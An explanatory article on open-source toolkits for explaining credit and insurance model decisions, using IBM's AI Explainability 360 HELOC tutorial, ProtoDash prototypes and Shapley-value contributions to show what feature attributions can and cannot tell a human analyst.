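# Open-source toolkits for explaining credit and insurance decisions, and what feature contributions can tell a human analyst

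## What happens between a model's score and an analyst's decision?

Lenders and insurers use statistical models to estimate how likely a borrower is to fall behind on payments, how much a driver will cost to insure, and whether a claim deserves a closer look. The model produces a numerical score for each case, and the institution acts on it. A reviewer can check little from the score alone, so several open-source toolkits add an explanation, often a list of the inputs that raised or lowered the score and by how much. One such toolkit is IBM's AI Explainability 360, whose credit tutorial follows a home-equity applicant, number 1272, from credit report to rejection.

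### A loan application

Applicant 1272 wants a home equity line of credit (HELOC), which lets a homeowner borrow as needed against the house. The lender obtains a credit report and converts it into features, which are the model's inputs. The tutorial's model takes 23 features, including the number of requests for credit in the last six months and card balance as a share of credit limit. For Applicant 1272, these are five and 57%.

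The model is a small neural network with two outputs, one for "Bad" (the applicant will fall seriously behind) and one for "Good". For applicant 1272 the outputs are 0.407 for Bad and −0.392 for Good. The tutorial prints these under the label "prediction probabilities", which they cannot be, since one is negative. They are raw values, and the usual conversion, the softmax function, gives

$$P(\text{Bad}) = \frac{e^{0.407}}{e^{0.407}+e^{-0.392}} \approx 0.69$$

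That 0.69 can serve as the score. The cut-off is the score at which the institution changes its decision. The tutorial uses whichever output is larger, which is equivalent to a cut-off of 0.5, so the model classifies applicant 1272 as a rejection.

Lenders use more than one cut-off. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, a guide for non-technical readers, describes how lenders sort applicants into risk tiers by estimated probability of default, choose which tiers to approve based on market conditions and their own appetite for risk, often charge the riskier tiers more, and then set the amount or limit. Lenders also apply policy rules regardless of the score, such as requiring applicants to pass an identity check or capping total borrowing against the property.

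Many applications go through this process without anyone looking at them. FinRegLab notes that lenders automate underwriting so that they can decide in real time, for example when a shop issues a credit card at the point of sale. An analyst in such a system sees only the applications that the lender's rules refer for review, perhaps those with scores close to a cut-off or with contradictory data. In the tutorial, by contrast, a loan officer makes the final decision based on the model's output. This difference matters for any claim about human oversight, because an explanation can help an analyst only with the applications they review.

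### A motor claim

In claims handling, the score often determines which claims a human reviews. In an invented example, a driver insures a car worth $8,000, and the insurer's pricing model sets the premium from age, mileage and address. Twenty-three days later the driver has an accident, waits nine days to report it, and sends in a repair estimate of $4,800. The insurer's fraud model scores the claim 0.71 out of 1. The insurer refers every claim above 0.60 to an investigator and automatically pays the rest if they pass its policy rules (the premium is up to date, the policy covers this driver). The investigator reads the file, phones the garage, and then pays, reduces or refuses the claim.

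FinRegLab draws the same contrast between models that flag suspicious items for further review and underwriting models, which feed directly into decisions to lend or refuse. Surveys by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, are consistent with this. NAIC (2023) found that most of the models home and motor insurers used to refer claims for investigation augmented human decisions. Mondaq (2022) reported that 70% of the motor insurers in the association's survey used AI or machine learning in claims. Hilton, in *NAIC survey*, put the number of respondents at 193 and noted that only a minority used it for underwriting or rating. These figures are almost four years old and probably understate present use.

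When claims are referred by score, investigators can correct only some of the model's mistakes. They can clear an honest driver whom the model flagged, but a fraudulent claim with a score of 0.20 goes straight to payment, and even a good explanation won't bring it to anyone's attention.

### What the analyst has on the screen

The overlay is the display that shows an analyst a score and its explanation beside the case file. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), from the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describe one in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They built it for an experiment and modelled it on professional risk tools. One panel shows the model's score, its percentile and a plot of all scores in the dataset. A bar chart shows the four features with the largest contributions, together with reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "Age value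 of 70 is high". A data explorer shows the case's raw features, how common each value is and, for categorical features, the category's past risk record. The analyst can read these data but cannot change them to see how the score would respond.

A contribution is the signed amount of a score that an explanation method assigns to one feature. Suppose that the average motor claim has a score of 0.15. The invented claim then stands 0.56 above the average, and an explanation might divide the difference like this:

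| Feature | Value in this claim | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Days from start of policy to accident | 23 | +0.24 |
| Days from accident to report | 9 | +0.17 |
| Repair estimate as share of car's value | 60% | +0.12 |
| Claims in the past five years | 0 | −0.05 |
| All other features together | | +0.08 |

An overlay limited to four bars would leave out the last row, so the analyst would see bars adding up to 0.48 and not the remaining 0.08. The figures also depend on what the claim is compared with. The 23 days would look much less remarkable against the average claim from a new policyholder than against the average of all claims. FinRegLab points out that every explanation method relies on a reference point like this, even if no one states it.

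The Feedzai overlay uses a fixed rule to turn feature contributions into reason codes, so agreement between the chart and the reason codes gives the analyst no additional evidence. To test either, the analyst has to check the case data or ask someone outside the system, such as the garage or the applicant.

A chart like this is a local explanation, which describes one decision. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all cases, for instance that a higher share of used credit raises the score throughout the portfolio. The two can differ, because a feature that matters little on average may dominate a particular decision.

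The chart usually comes from a post-hoc explainer, a method applied to a finished model to describe its outputs. The best-known are LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. FinRegLab warns that post-hoc explainers simplify, which raises the question of when to trust them. The alternative is a directly interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read, such as a short list of rules or a score that adds up points.

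### Who asks for an explanation

The AI Explainability 360 tutorial distinguishes three users: a data scientist, a loan officer and a bank customer. *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023) adds the regulator and considers the lender as a whole instead of the loan officer.

The model developer mostly needs global explanations, to find out before launch whether the model has learned quirks of its training data or will fail in a region it has no data from. For example, the tutorial suggests that the data scientist might look into the unusual applicants, fewer than 1%, who owe more on their cards than their limits allow. An applicant or claimant cares about a single case, and wants to know why the institution refused them and what they would have to change if they try again. A regulator supervises a whole institution, and Davis and colleagues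 propose tests of fairness and of behaviour in extreme scenarios for this purpose. The NAIC's draft *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool* starts with more basic information, using a form on which an insurer states how many models it runs in each operation, including claims, and how many of them affect consumers. Legal duties to give reasons add further requirements.

An explanation of how the model reached a score of 0.69 is useful to a loan officer only insofar as it helps them judge whether 0.69 is reasonable for this applicant. That judgment depends partly on facts about the applicant that no description of the model contains.

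### The HELOC records

Applicant 1272 comes from a public dataset often used in research on explanations. FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, supplied it for the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, a competition that was, according to OpenML, a collaboration with Google and several universities. The dataset has 10,459 anonymised records with 23 predictors each. FICO labels 5,000 of them "Good" and 5,459 "Bad". "Bad" means the borrower was at least 90 days past due at least once in the 24 months after the account opened.

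Many field names use "trade", the credit bureaus' word for a credit account. These are some of the less obvious fields, with the values the tutorial gives for applicant 1272:

| Field | Meaning | Applicant 1272 |
|---|---|---|
| ExternalRiskEstimate | FICO's summary of the credit record; higher is safer | 65 |
| AverageMInFile | Average age of accounts, in months | 52 |
| NumSatisfactoryTrades | Number of accounts in good standing | 17 |
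| PercentTradesNeverDelq | Percentage of accounts never paid late | 100 |
| MSinceMostRecentDelq | Months since the last late payment | 0 |
| NumInqLast6M | Requests for new credit in the last six months | 5 |
| NetFractionRevolvingBurden | Card and similar balances as a percentage of limits | 57 |
| NetFractionInstallBurden | Balance on fixed-payment loans as a percentage of the original amount | 79 |

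ExternalRiskEstimate is itself a score, which FICO computes from all the credit bureau's information, and it provides most of the predictive power. Davis and colleagues found that a single rule, classing everyone below 72 as Bad, was right for 70.7% of borrowers, compared with 74.75% for their best neural network using all the features. This field may easily top a contribution chart. The analyst then learns that the model's score is poor largely because the FICO score is poor, but the dataset doesn't break down the FICO score.

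The zero for months since the last late payment is stranger. Read literally, it means that applicant 1272 paid late in the current month, but the line above it shows that the applicant has never paid late. The raw file uses negative codes for special situations, and Davis and colleagues explain that −7 in this field marks a borrower with no late payment to count from. The tutorial evidently turned that code into a zero when it prepared the data for the neural network. An analyst who took an overlay's case data at face value could count a clean record against the applicant. At least one special code appears in 7,957 of the 10,459 records, and 588 records contain nothing else.

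The dataset also differs from the applications a lender actually receives. Davis and colleagues describe it as a set of borrowers who received a HELOC between March 2000 and March 2002. If so, nobody turned applicant 1272 down, and the tutorial is presenting a model output as a "rejection". FICO also resampled the data. Default is rare among actual borrowers, but 52% of these records are Bad, so a score of 0.69 from a model trained on them does not estimate the risk in an ordinary loan book.

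### Two ways for a reviewer to go wrong

The tutorial's neural network classifies 72.2% of its test cases correctly. A reviewer can accept its output when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance).

| | Analyst accepts | Analyst overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| **Model wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct decision: error caught |

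The rate at which analysts override the model cannot by itself separate good reviewing from bad. Imagine 100 cases of which the model gets 72 right. An analyst who accepts everything is also right 72 times. A more sceptical colleague overrides 20 outputs, eight of them wrong and twelve of them right, and finishes with 68 correct decisions. The colleague has caught eight errors and still done worse than a rubber stamp. (A lender might accept that trade if the errors caught were the expensive ones, since a bad loan and a lost customer do not cost the same.)

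In the tutorial's example, the loan officer never overrides the model. The officer compares applicant 1272 with five similar past applicants, all marked Bad, and because of the similarity "takes the more conservative decision" to reject. But the software chose those five only from applicants the network had classed as Bad, as it had applicant 1272, so the comparison was very unlikely to support approval. Readers also can't check the decision against applicant 1272's actual repayment, because the "Bad" listed under that heading is a copy of the network's prediction.

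Filling in the table requires knowing the true outcome of each application. The HELOC data include an outcome for every record, because every borrower in them received credit, so they are convenient for experiments that count reviewers' mistakes. A working lender learns the outcomes only of the applications it approves. It will see the default within a year or two if an analyst wrongly accepts the model's approval, but it gets no repayment record if the analyst wrongly accepts a rejection, because the applicant goes elsewhere.

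## What do AI Explainability 360 and the other open-source toolkits provide?

An analyst's overlay depends on which explanation method the developer chose, and the toolkits differ mainly in the range of methods they offer. AI Explainability 360 has an unusually wide range. IBM Research released it in August 2019 with eight explanation methods and two metrics for checking explanations. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) justifies this variety by arguing that users need different things from an explanation and that no single method works best for all of them.

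### From IBM's release to version 0.3.0

Version 0.2.0 of AI Explainability 360 added LIME and SHAP, according to the project's release notes (Trusted-AI, *AI Explainability Toolkit v0.3.0*). The LF AI & Data Foundation, an open-governance body with more than 50 corporate and university members, accepted the toolkit as an incubator project in September 2020. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) reports 26,218 downloads of the package by September 2021. The toolkit's Apache 2.0 licence lets a lender use it commercially without charge and distribute software derived from it. IBM has built the toolkit into its commercial product Cloud Pak for Data.

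The same paper announced that version 0.2.2, planned for December 2021, would add four methods based on counterfactuals and influence functions (estimates of how much each training record affected an output). The release notes skip from 0.2.1 to 0.3.0, and the list of methods in 0.3.0 names none of the four papers behind the planned methods. Version 0.3.0 added other methods, including several for time series and one that finds rules describing where two models disagree, which could help a lender that is about to replace its scoring model.

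In May 2026, the newest version of AI Explainability 360 on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, was still 0.3.0. That version includes a method published in 2023, so it dates from 2023 or later. The installation notes on its PyPI page still describe 0.3.0 as coming to PyPI "soon", which suggests that nobody has revised them since the upload.

The supported software versions are a bigger practical problem. Most of the methods run on Python 3.10, whose support is due to end in October 2026. SHAP and the contrastive method need Python 3.6, which Python's developers stopped supporting in December 2021. According to the notes, users may be unable to install the contrastive method alongside the rule learners. The credit tutorial uses the contrastive method for the bank customer and the rule learners for the data scientist, so a bank would probably need two Python environments to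 reproduce the whole tutorial on version 0.3.0. A team that only wants SHAP contributions can install the SHAP library directly and has little reason to use IBM's toolkit.

### How the toolkit sorts explanations

Arya and colleagues arranged explanation methods in a small decision tree, so that a developer could find a suitable one by answering a few questions:

1. Will the explanation be static, or will the user be able to ask for more? The toolkit concentrates on static explanations.
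2. Does the user want to understand the data or the model?
3. If the model, does the user want a local explanation or a global one?
4. Is the model directly interpretable, or does it need a post-hoc explainer? (A third possibility is a model trained to produce a reason with each output.)
5. What form should the explanation take? For a local post-hoc explanation the choice is between features and samples, meaning other cases from the data.

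In IBM's decision tree for choosing an explanation method, a loan officer who wants to check a recommendation selects a static, local, post-hoc explanation of a model, then "samples". This leads to ProtoDash, a method that retrieves similar past applicants. A rejected applicant makes the same choices until the last question, where "features" leads to the contrastive method. LIME and SHAP also belong under "features", so in IBM's scheme a contribution chart is closer to what a rejected applicant needs than to what a loan officer needs.

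The software has a slightly different arrangement, because a programmer also has to know what each method requires as input.

| Type of explainer | What it requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data explainer | A dataset | ProtoDash |
| Directly interpretable | Labelled data, from which it trains a model of its own | The rule learners BRCG and GLRM; TED |
| Local post-hoc, black-box | The finished model's outputs | LIME, SHAP |
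| Local post-hoc, white-box | The model's internals, such as its loss function | The contrastive method |
| Global post-hoc | Outputs or internals, depending on the method | ProfWeight, which uses a complex model to improve a simpler one |

An insurer that buys its fraud score from a vendor is unlikely to get access to the model's internals, which white-box explainers need. It may still be able to use black-box explainers such as LIME and SHAP, which need only the scores that come back when it sends in altered claims. For LIME and SHAP, the toolkit contains only wrappers, short pieces of code that pass a request to the libraries their inventors wrote, so the results should match those from the original libraries.

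TED requires past decisions together with the reasons loan officers gave for them, and few lenders have such records. It learns to predict both the decision and the reason, so its prediction for a new case comes with a reason in the officers' own vocabulary.

The toolkit's two metrics, faithfulness and monotonicity, compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, and neither takes account of whether borrowers repaid.

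One financial institution tried the toolkit on a set of its own models, and its data science team wanted answers to four questions. Arya and colleagues matched each question to methods in the toolkit:

| The team's question | Methods |
|---|---|
| Which features matter most to the model in general? | BRCG, GLRM, ProfWeight |
| Which features drove this decision? | LIME, SHAP |
| What is the smallest change that would alter the decision? | Contrastive methods |
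| Do similar cases get the same decision? | ProtoDash |

They add that the toolkit inspired some of the questions. All four are about the model, and answering them would not show whether it is wrong about a particular applicant.

### Three users, three explanations

The credit tutorial gives each user a different kind of explanation. It trains two directly interpretable models for the data scientist, one a pair of if-then rules and the other a weighted sum of simple conditions. It searches for small changes to the customer's application that would have turned the rejection into an approval. It shows the loan officer five similar past applicants.

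AI Explainability 360's tutorial shows the loan officer similar earlier applicants, chosen by ProtoDash, rather than a list of contributions. ProtoDash looks for cases that resemble the applicant in different ways. For example, an applicant might deserve rejection both for having few satisfactory accounts, like one earlier applicant, and for having high debts, like another. A plain search for the nearest records might return five people with few accounts. The tutorial calls ProtoDash's approach "arguably a better explanation for a bank employee", but reports no test with bank employees.

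Similar past cases can help a loan officer, who has experience comparing borrowers but not interpreting a neural network's arithmetic. A past case can also show what happened to the loan, which feature contributions cannot. However, a similar case does not show which of its similarities affected the score.

The tutorial prints a second table beside the five applicants, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature of each past applicant. Each number measures how close two people's values for that feature are. The numbers look like contributions, but they would be the same if the network ignored the feature.

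### How ProtoDash chooses similar applicants

ProtoDash comes from *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017). It selects a few cases, called prototypes, and gives each a weight of zero or more. It needs a kernel, a function that returns a larger number the more alike two cases are.

Write $\mu_j$ for the similarity between candidate $j$ and the applicant, $K_{ij}$ for the similarity between candidates $i$ and $j$, and $w_j$ for the weight of candidate $j$. ProtoDash looks for weights that make this quantity as large as possible:

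$$l(w)=\sum_j w_j\,\mu_j-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_i\,w_j\,K_{ij}$$

The first term grows when the chosen candidates resemble the applicant. The second grows when they resemble one another, and it is subtracted, so near-duplicates reduce the total. Maximising $l(w)$ is equivalent to minimising the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two groups of cases are. Here the groups are the weighted prototypes and a single applicant.

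Trying every possible set of five candidates from several thousand would take far too long. *An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024) sets out the shortcut as two steps that repeat:

1. For every candidate not yet chosen, calculate $\mu_j-\sum_i K_{ji}w_i$, which is its similarity to the applicant minus its weighted similarity to the prototypes already chosen. Choose the candidate with the highest result.
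2. Recalculate the weights of all the chosen prototypes together, so that $l(w)$ is as large as it can be with those prototypes.

The procedure stops when it has the number of prototypes the user asked for, or when another one would add too little.

A small invented example shows how ProtoDash avoids duplicates. Suppose three past applicants, A, B and C, have similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50 to the current one, and each has a similarity of 1 to itself. A and B have nearly identical records, with a similarity of 0.95, while A and C have a similarity of only 0.20. ProtoDash chooses A first and gives it a weight of 0.90. In the next round, B scores 0.85 − 0.95 × 0.90 = −0.005 and C scores 0.50 − 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.32. ProtoDash therefore chooses C as the second prototype, although B resembles the current applicant much more closely. It then recalculates the weights as 0.83 for A and 0.33 for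 C.

The tutorial then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which gives 0.71 and 0.29 in this example. This removes information about how large the original weights were. If every candidate were a poor match, all the original weights could be small, but the best candidate might still show 0.7 or 0.8 after the division. The figure is a prototype's share of the total weight, not a percentage of similarity or a probability.

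The shortcut may miss the best possible set, but *An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* cites a proof that the $l(w)$ of the set found is always at least a certain fraction of the best value. This doesn't guarantee that the prototypes are good evidence about an applicant's risk.

After the neural network has narrowed the search to records it classes as Bad, ProtoDash compares only the features of those records, without using the network. A feature that hardly affects the network's score can therefore make two applicants look similar just as easily as one that dominates it.

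### The five applicants beside number 1272

For applicant 1272, the closest prototype has a weight of 0.78, and the other four share the remaining 0.22. The table lists the prototypes in the tutorial's order, with some of their features.

| Feature | Applicant 1272 | Prototype 1 | Prototype 2 | Prototype 3 | Prototype 4 | Prototype 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO's summary of the credit record | 65 | 73 | 61 | 64 | 55 | 0 |
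| Average age of accounts, months | 52 | 53 | 32 | 13 | 100 | 383 |
| Accounts in good standing | 17 | 19 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 1 |
| Requests for credit, last six months | 5 | 0 | 1 | 66 | 0 | 1 |
| Card balance as % of limit | 57 | 31 | 232 | 65 | 84 | 0 |
| % of accounts never paid late | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| Months since last late payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight | | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

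Prototype 1 looks like a better risk than applicant 1272, with a higher FICO summary, much less of the available card credit used and no recent requests for more credit. The tutorial's two-line rule for the data scientist would class prototype 1 as Good and applicant 1272 as Bad. A loan officer who compared the two records might well wonder whether the network had misclassified prototype 1. If it had, resembling prototype 1 would be a poor reason to reject an applicant.

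The officer can't settle the matter from the screen, because the "Bad" under each prototype is also only the network's classification, and the network misclassifies about 26% of the training records. The prototypes come from the training data, so their true outcomes are available. If the tutorial had printed the actual repayment record next to each prototype, the officer would have had some evidence from outside the model.

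The table of feature similarities has a fault of its own. It shows 0.83 for the number of credit requests, comparing the applicant's five with prototype 1's none. The formula is

$$\text{similarity}=e^{-|x-z|/s}$$

where $x$ and $z$ are the two people's values and $s$ is the standard deviation of the feature among the five prototypes. Prototype 3 has 66 requests, the highest number in the dataset according to the column ranges on Hugging Face, a site that hosts public datasets. That single record stretches $s$ to about 26, so a difference of five looks small. Without prototype 3 the standard deviation would be 0.5 and the same comparison would give a similarity of almost zero.

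Most of this can be fixed. A lender could let ProtoDash search all past applicants, not just those with the same classification, to learn whether similar people received the same decision. Version 0.3.0 also includes a method that finds the nearest past case with a different classification, and the user can substitute real outcomes for the model's. An insurer could do the same with the motor claim that scored 0.71, and show the investigator the most similar past claims and what earlier investigators concluded about them. If four out of five similar claims proved honest, that would be a reason to doubt the score. However, the insurer would have such findings only for claims that somebody investigated.

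### A clean record coded as zero

Applicant 1272 has a zero for months since the last late payment, evidently converted from −7. This zero conflicts with the percentage of accounts never paid late and with two fields for the severity of the worst late payment, one covering the past year and the other the whole history. Both of those fields have the safest value on their scales. According to FICO's data dictionary, which the tutorial reproduces in part, risk falls as the months since the last late payment increase, so zero is the riskiest value an ordinary record can have.

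The tutorial's own tables suggest this conversion. Among the first ten raw records, the three borrowers with 100% of accounts never paid late all have −7 in this field. After preparing the data for its neural network, the tutorial prints nine different records with no late payments, and all nine have a zero in the field.

The tutorial explains only that some values are negative and need filtering. AIX360's documentation, *Datasets*, names a default preprocessing function for the HELOC data but doesn't describe what it does to the codes. The change from −7 to 0 is therefore an inference from the printed tables, though it is hard to think of another explanation for them.

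The data scientist's part of the same tutorial avoids this problem because its code marks the special values as missing, "as opposed to replacing them with zeros or mean values". One condition in the data scientist's weighted model lowers the estimated odds of good repayment by about a quarter for anyone whose last late payment was within the past 21 months. If the field were zero instead of missing, this condition would also apply to a borrower who has never paid late, which could affect a decision.

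It is less clear whether the zero harmed applicant 1272's score from the neural network. The network was trained on data with the same substitution, so it may have learned that a zero is harmless when 100% of accounts have never been late. Finding out would require retraining the network with the codes handled properly and comparing the two scores.

Other researchers handled the code with more care, though they disagreed about how:

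- *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) compared repayment rates and concluded that −7 most likely meant no late payment in the past seven years. The study replaced it with 84 months. The largest genuine value in the dataset is 83, so this put clean borrowers at the safest end of the scale, the opposite end from zero.
- The same study found that −7 had another meaning in the field for months since the last request for credit, where it seemed to mark a request within the past seven days. There it did substitute zero.
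- *TIP* (2017) split each feature into three columns, two for the special codes and one for ordinary values, which lets a model learn separately what each code implies.
- *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) left the codes as they were for its decision trees and, when it sorted the values into groups, added an indicator showing that a value was special.

A separate column or indicator seems the safest of these, since it doesn't require guessing a number for something that never happened. It also lets the developer of an overlay print "no late payments" instead of a zero.

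No explanation method would have corrected the error. If SHAP assigned a large harmful contribution to "months since last late payment: 0", the chart could be accurate about the network and still lead the officer to believe something false about the applicant.

In the tutorial, the officer does draw a false conclusion, although without a contribution chart. Ten of the 23 features of prototype 1 are highly similar to applicant 1272's, and the tutorial attributes the rejection to similar delinquency behaviour. Six of those ten features concern late payments. Applicant 1272 and prototype 1 have identical values on all six, and the values show that neither has ever paid late. Three of the other four prototypes also have no late accounts by percentage. Delinquency behaviour would therefore support approving the application.

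The tutorial's approved applicant, number 8, may involve a similar mistake in the opposite direction. The officer is reassured that this applicant belongs to a group with "practically no debt", and the tutorial points to the balance on fixed-payment loans, which is 0% of the original amount. But the same record has one fixed-payment loan with a balance outstanding. Among the first ten raw records two have exactly this combination of one such loan and no usable percentage, and there the percentage is −8, the code for missing information. So the reassuring zero was probably a gap in the data. (Applicant 8 does have low card debt, at 3% of the limit, and may be a perfectly good risk.)

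Both mistakes occurred in a demonstration by the toolkit's developers, on a dataset that many other researchers have studied. A loan officer could have caught the first by comparing two adjacent lines of the credit record. The second is harder to notice because a zero balance is ordinary for a borrower.

### How the other toolkits compare

In 2019 Arya and colleagues compared AI Explainability 360, which they had developed, with eight other toolkits and found that only theirs had all six of the capabilities they looked for. None of the others was marked as offering explanations tailored to particular types of user. Their table listed only local post-hoc explainers for Alibi, but directly interpretable models and both local and global post-hoc explainers for InterpretML. Because the comparison is seven years old and came from the toolkit's own developers, it is better evidence of what they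 were aiming at than of what the alternatives contain now.

The table below compares what each toolkit would give a credit or insurance team. DiCE, which was not in IBM's comparison, is a library for counterfactual explanations, which are changed versions of a case that would have received a different decision.

| Toolkit | Main methods | Output | Use with tabular credit and insurance models |
|---|---|---|---|
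| AI Explainability 360 | Rule learners, ProtoDash, contrastive explanations, wrappers for LIME and SHAP | Rules, similar cases, changed cases or contributions | Most useful for similar cases; some methods need an obsolete version of Python |
| SHAP | Estimates of Shapley values | A signed contribution for each feature | Supplies contribution charts directly; the user has to choose a reference population |
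| LIME | A simple linear model fitted around one case | Signed weights, usually for a few features | Works from scores alone, so it can explain a vendor's model |
| InterpretML | Directly interpretable models and post-hoc explainers | A readable additive model, or an explanation of an existing model | Best considered before a lender has settled on a model |
| Alibi | Mainly local post-hoc explainers | Conditions that keep a decision the same, or changes that alter it | Can supplement contributions where an analyst asks "what if?" |
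| DALEX | Local and global post-hoc explainers | Contributions for one case, and plots of a feature's effect over many | Suits a validation team that is comparing several models |
| DiCE | Counterfactual search | Several changed versions of one case | Suits a rejected applicant; the user should rule out impossible changes, such as a lower age |

Several of these packages overlap, so using a second one doesn't necessarily provide an independent check. If an overlay takes its feature contributions from the SHAP library and a validation team gets them through IBM's wrapper, both are running the same method, and agreement between them would show little more than that the two installations work.

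The SHAP library is the obvious starting point for a team that already has a scoring model and wants a contribution chart. A lender that is still choosing a model would do better to try InterpretML or IBM's rule learners first, because people may not need a post-hoc explainer for a model they can read. ProtoDash is worth adding if the lender can show real outcomes beside the prototypes it selects.

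Whichever it chooses, the lender has to go through the data dictionary, find every special code, and check how each one reaches the model and appears on the analyst's screen. No toolkit in the table does this. For the HELOC data, it means checking three codes in 23 fields, which would take perhaps a day.

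## How is a feature's contribution calculated?

The calculation is simplest for a score that adds a separate amount for each feature, as a traditional points scorecard does. Suppose a lender's risk score has only two features. It rises by 0.4 points for every percentage point of card limit in use and by 3 points for every recent request for credit. The average applicant uses 35% of the limit and has made 1.5 requests. Applicant 1272 uses 57% and has made five, so the contributions are

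$$\text{card use: } 0.4\times(57-35)=8.8 \qquad\quad \text{requests: } 3\times(5-1.5)=10.5$$

Together they account for all of the 19.3 points by which this applicant's score exceeds the average. For any linear score, the contribution of feature $i$ is its coefficient times its distance from the reference average:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, give this rule for linear models with independent features. (They start the sum from the model's intercept, but the contributions add up to the score only if the sum starts from the average score.)

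A feature can contribute zero even when the model uses it. An applicant who uses exactly 35% of the card limit gets zero for card use, however large the coefficient is, while one who uses 20% gets −6.

The rule also works for curves, as long as each feature has its own. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo subtract the curve's height at the reference value from its height at the applicant's value (*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, 2022). Their reference is an approved applicant instead of an average.

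### When two features act together

The division is less obvious when the effect of one feature depends on another. Here is an invented model that scores risk in points:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Low card use** | 10 | 30 |
| **High card use** | 20 | 70 |

An applicant with both problems scores 70, which is 60 points more than an applicant with neither. The amount due to card use depends on which problem comes first:

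| Order | Added by card use | Added by missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Missed payment first | 70 − 30 = 40 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| **Average** | **25** | **35** |

The averages are the Shapley values. High card use alone adds 10 points and a missed payment alone adds 20, so 30 of the 60 points arise only when the two occur together. The calculation splits this interaction equally, giving each feature 15 points.

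A contribution chart would show bars of 25 and 35 but not the interaction. It would look the same if high card use always added 25 points and a missed payment always added 35. Suppose an analyst discovers that the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake. Using the chart, the analyst would subtract 35 from 70 and expect a corrected score of 35, but the model would give 20. If the lender rejects everyone above 30, the analyst would reject an applicant whose recalculated score is low enough for approval.

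People seem to find an equal split reasonable. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) put a similar case to 34 people recruited online. The participants saw a small decision tree in which a patient's risk of a disease rises from an average of 20 to 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and were asked to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal division. But the participants could see from the tree that the symptoms interacted, which an analyst can't tell from the two bars alone.

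The same paper proposes SHAP interaction values, which separate the joint effect of two features from their individual effects. In the credit example, they would assign 10 points to card use, 20 to the missed payment and 30 to the combination. The 23 features in the HELOC data form 253 pairs, so an overlay could show only a few of them.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a model explanation the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the score and its reference value. For a model with $d$ features, the contribution of feature $i$ is

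$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features already revealed, called a coalition, $|S|$ is the number of features in it, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those features are known. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the coalition, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With two features, each coalition has a weight of ½, which gives the averages in the table above. With three, the weights are ⅓ when $i$ comes first, ⅙ for each of the two ways it can come second, and ⅓ when it comes last.

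Most models can't produce an output from only part of a credit report, so calculating $v(S)$ requires substitute values for the features not yet revealed. A common choice is to draw these values from the reference population and average the resulting outputs. Using a different reference population can change every contribution.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the four properties, or axioms, that lead to the formula:

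- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the whole difference between the score and its reference value.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always have the same effect, whatever else is known, get equal contributions.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two models' outputs, a feature's contribution to the score is the sum of its contributions to the two models.

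Once someone has chosen $v$, the Shapley value is the only division with all four properties. The credit example shows why. Its score above the baseline of 10 is the sum of three small models. The first adds 10 for high card use, the second adds 20 for a missed payment, and the third adds 30 if both are present. The first model doesn't use the missed payment, so by the dummy axiom the missed payment gets nothing from it, and by efficiency card use gets all 10. By the same reasoning, the missed payment gets all 20 from the second model. The two features are interchangeable in the third, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 15. By additivity, the totals must then be 25 for card use and 35 for the missed payment. The general proof breaks up any $v$ in the same way.

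The axioms give a good reason to avoid less careful ways of dividing a score. Saabas's older method for decision trees considers features only in the order in which the tree splits on them. In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, a tree gives a risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The tree splits on fever first, so the Saabas method assigns that patient 20 points for fever and 40 for cough. If the model is changed so that a cough always adds another 10 points, the new tree splits on cough first, and the Saabas contribution of cough falls from 40 to 25 even though cough now matters more. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Lundberg and Lee use the term "consistency" for the requirement that a feature's contribution should not fall when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect.

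The axioms do not require the result to show which part of a contribution came from an interaction. They also do not specify $v$, so two charts that use different choices of $v$ can satisfy all four axioms and still differ.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

An exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Each of the 23 HELOC features is either in a coalition or out of it, so there are 2²³ coalitions, about 8.4 million. If the software fills in the missing features from 100 reference cases, it needs up to 839 million model outputs to explain one applicant. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

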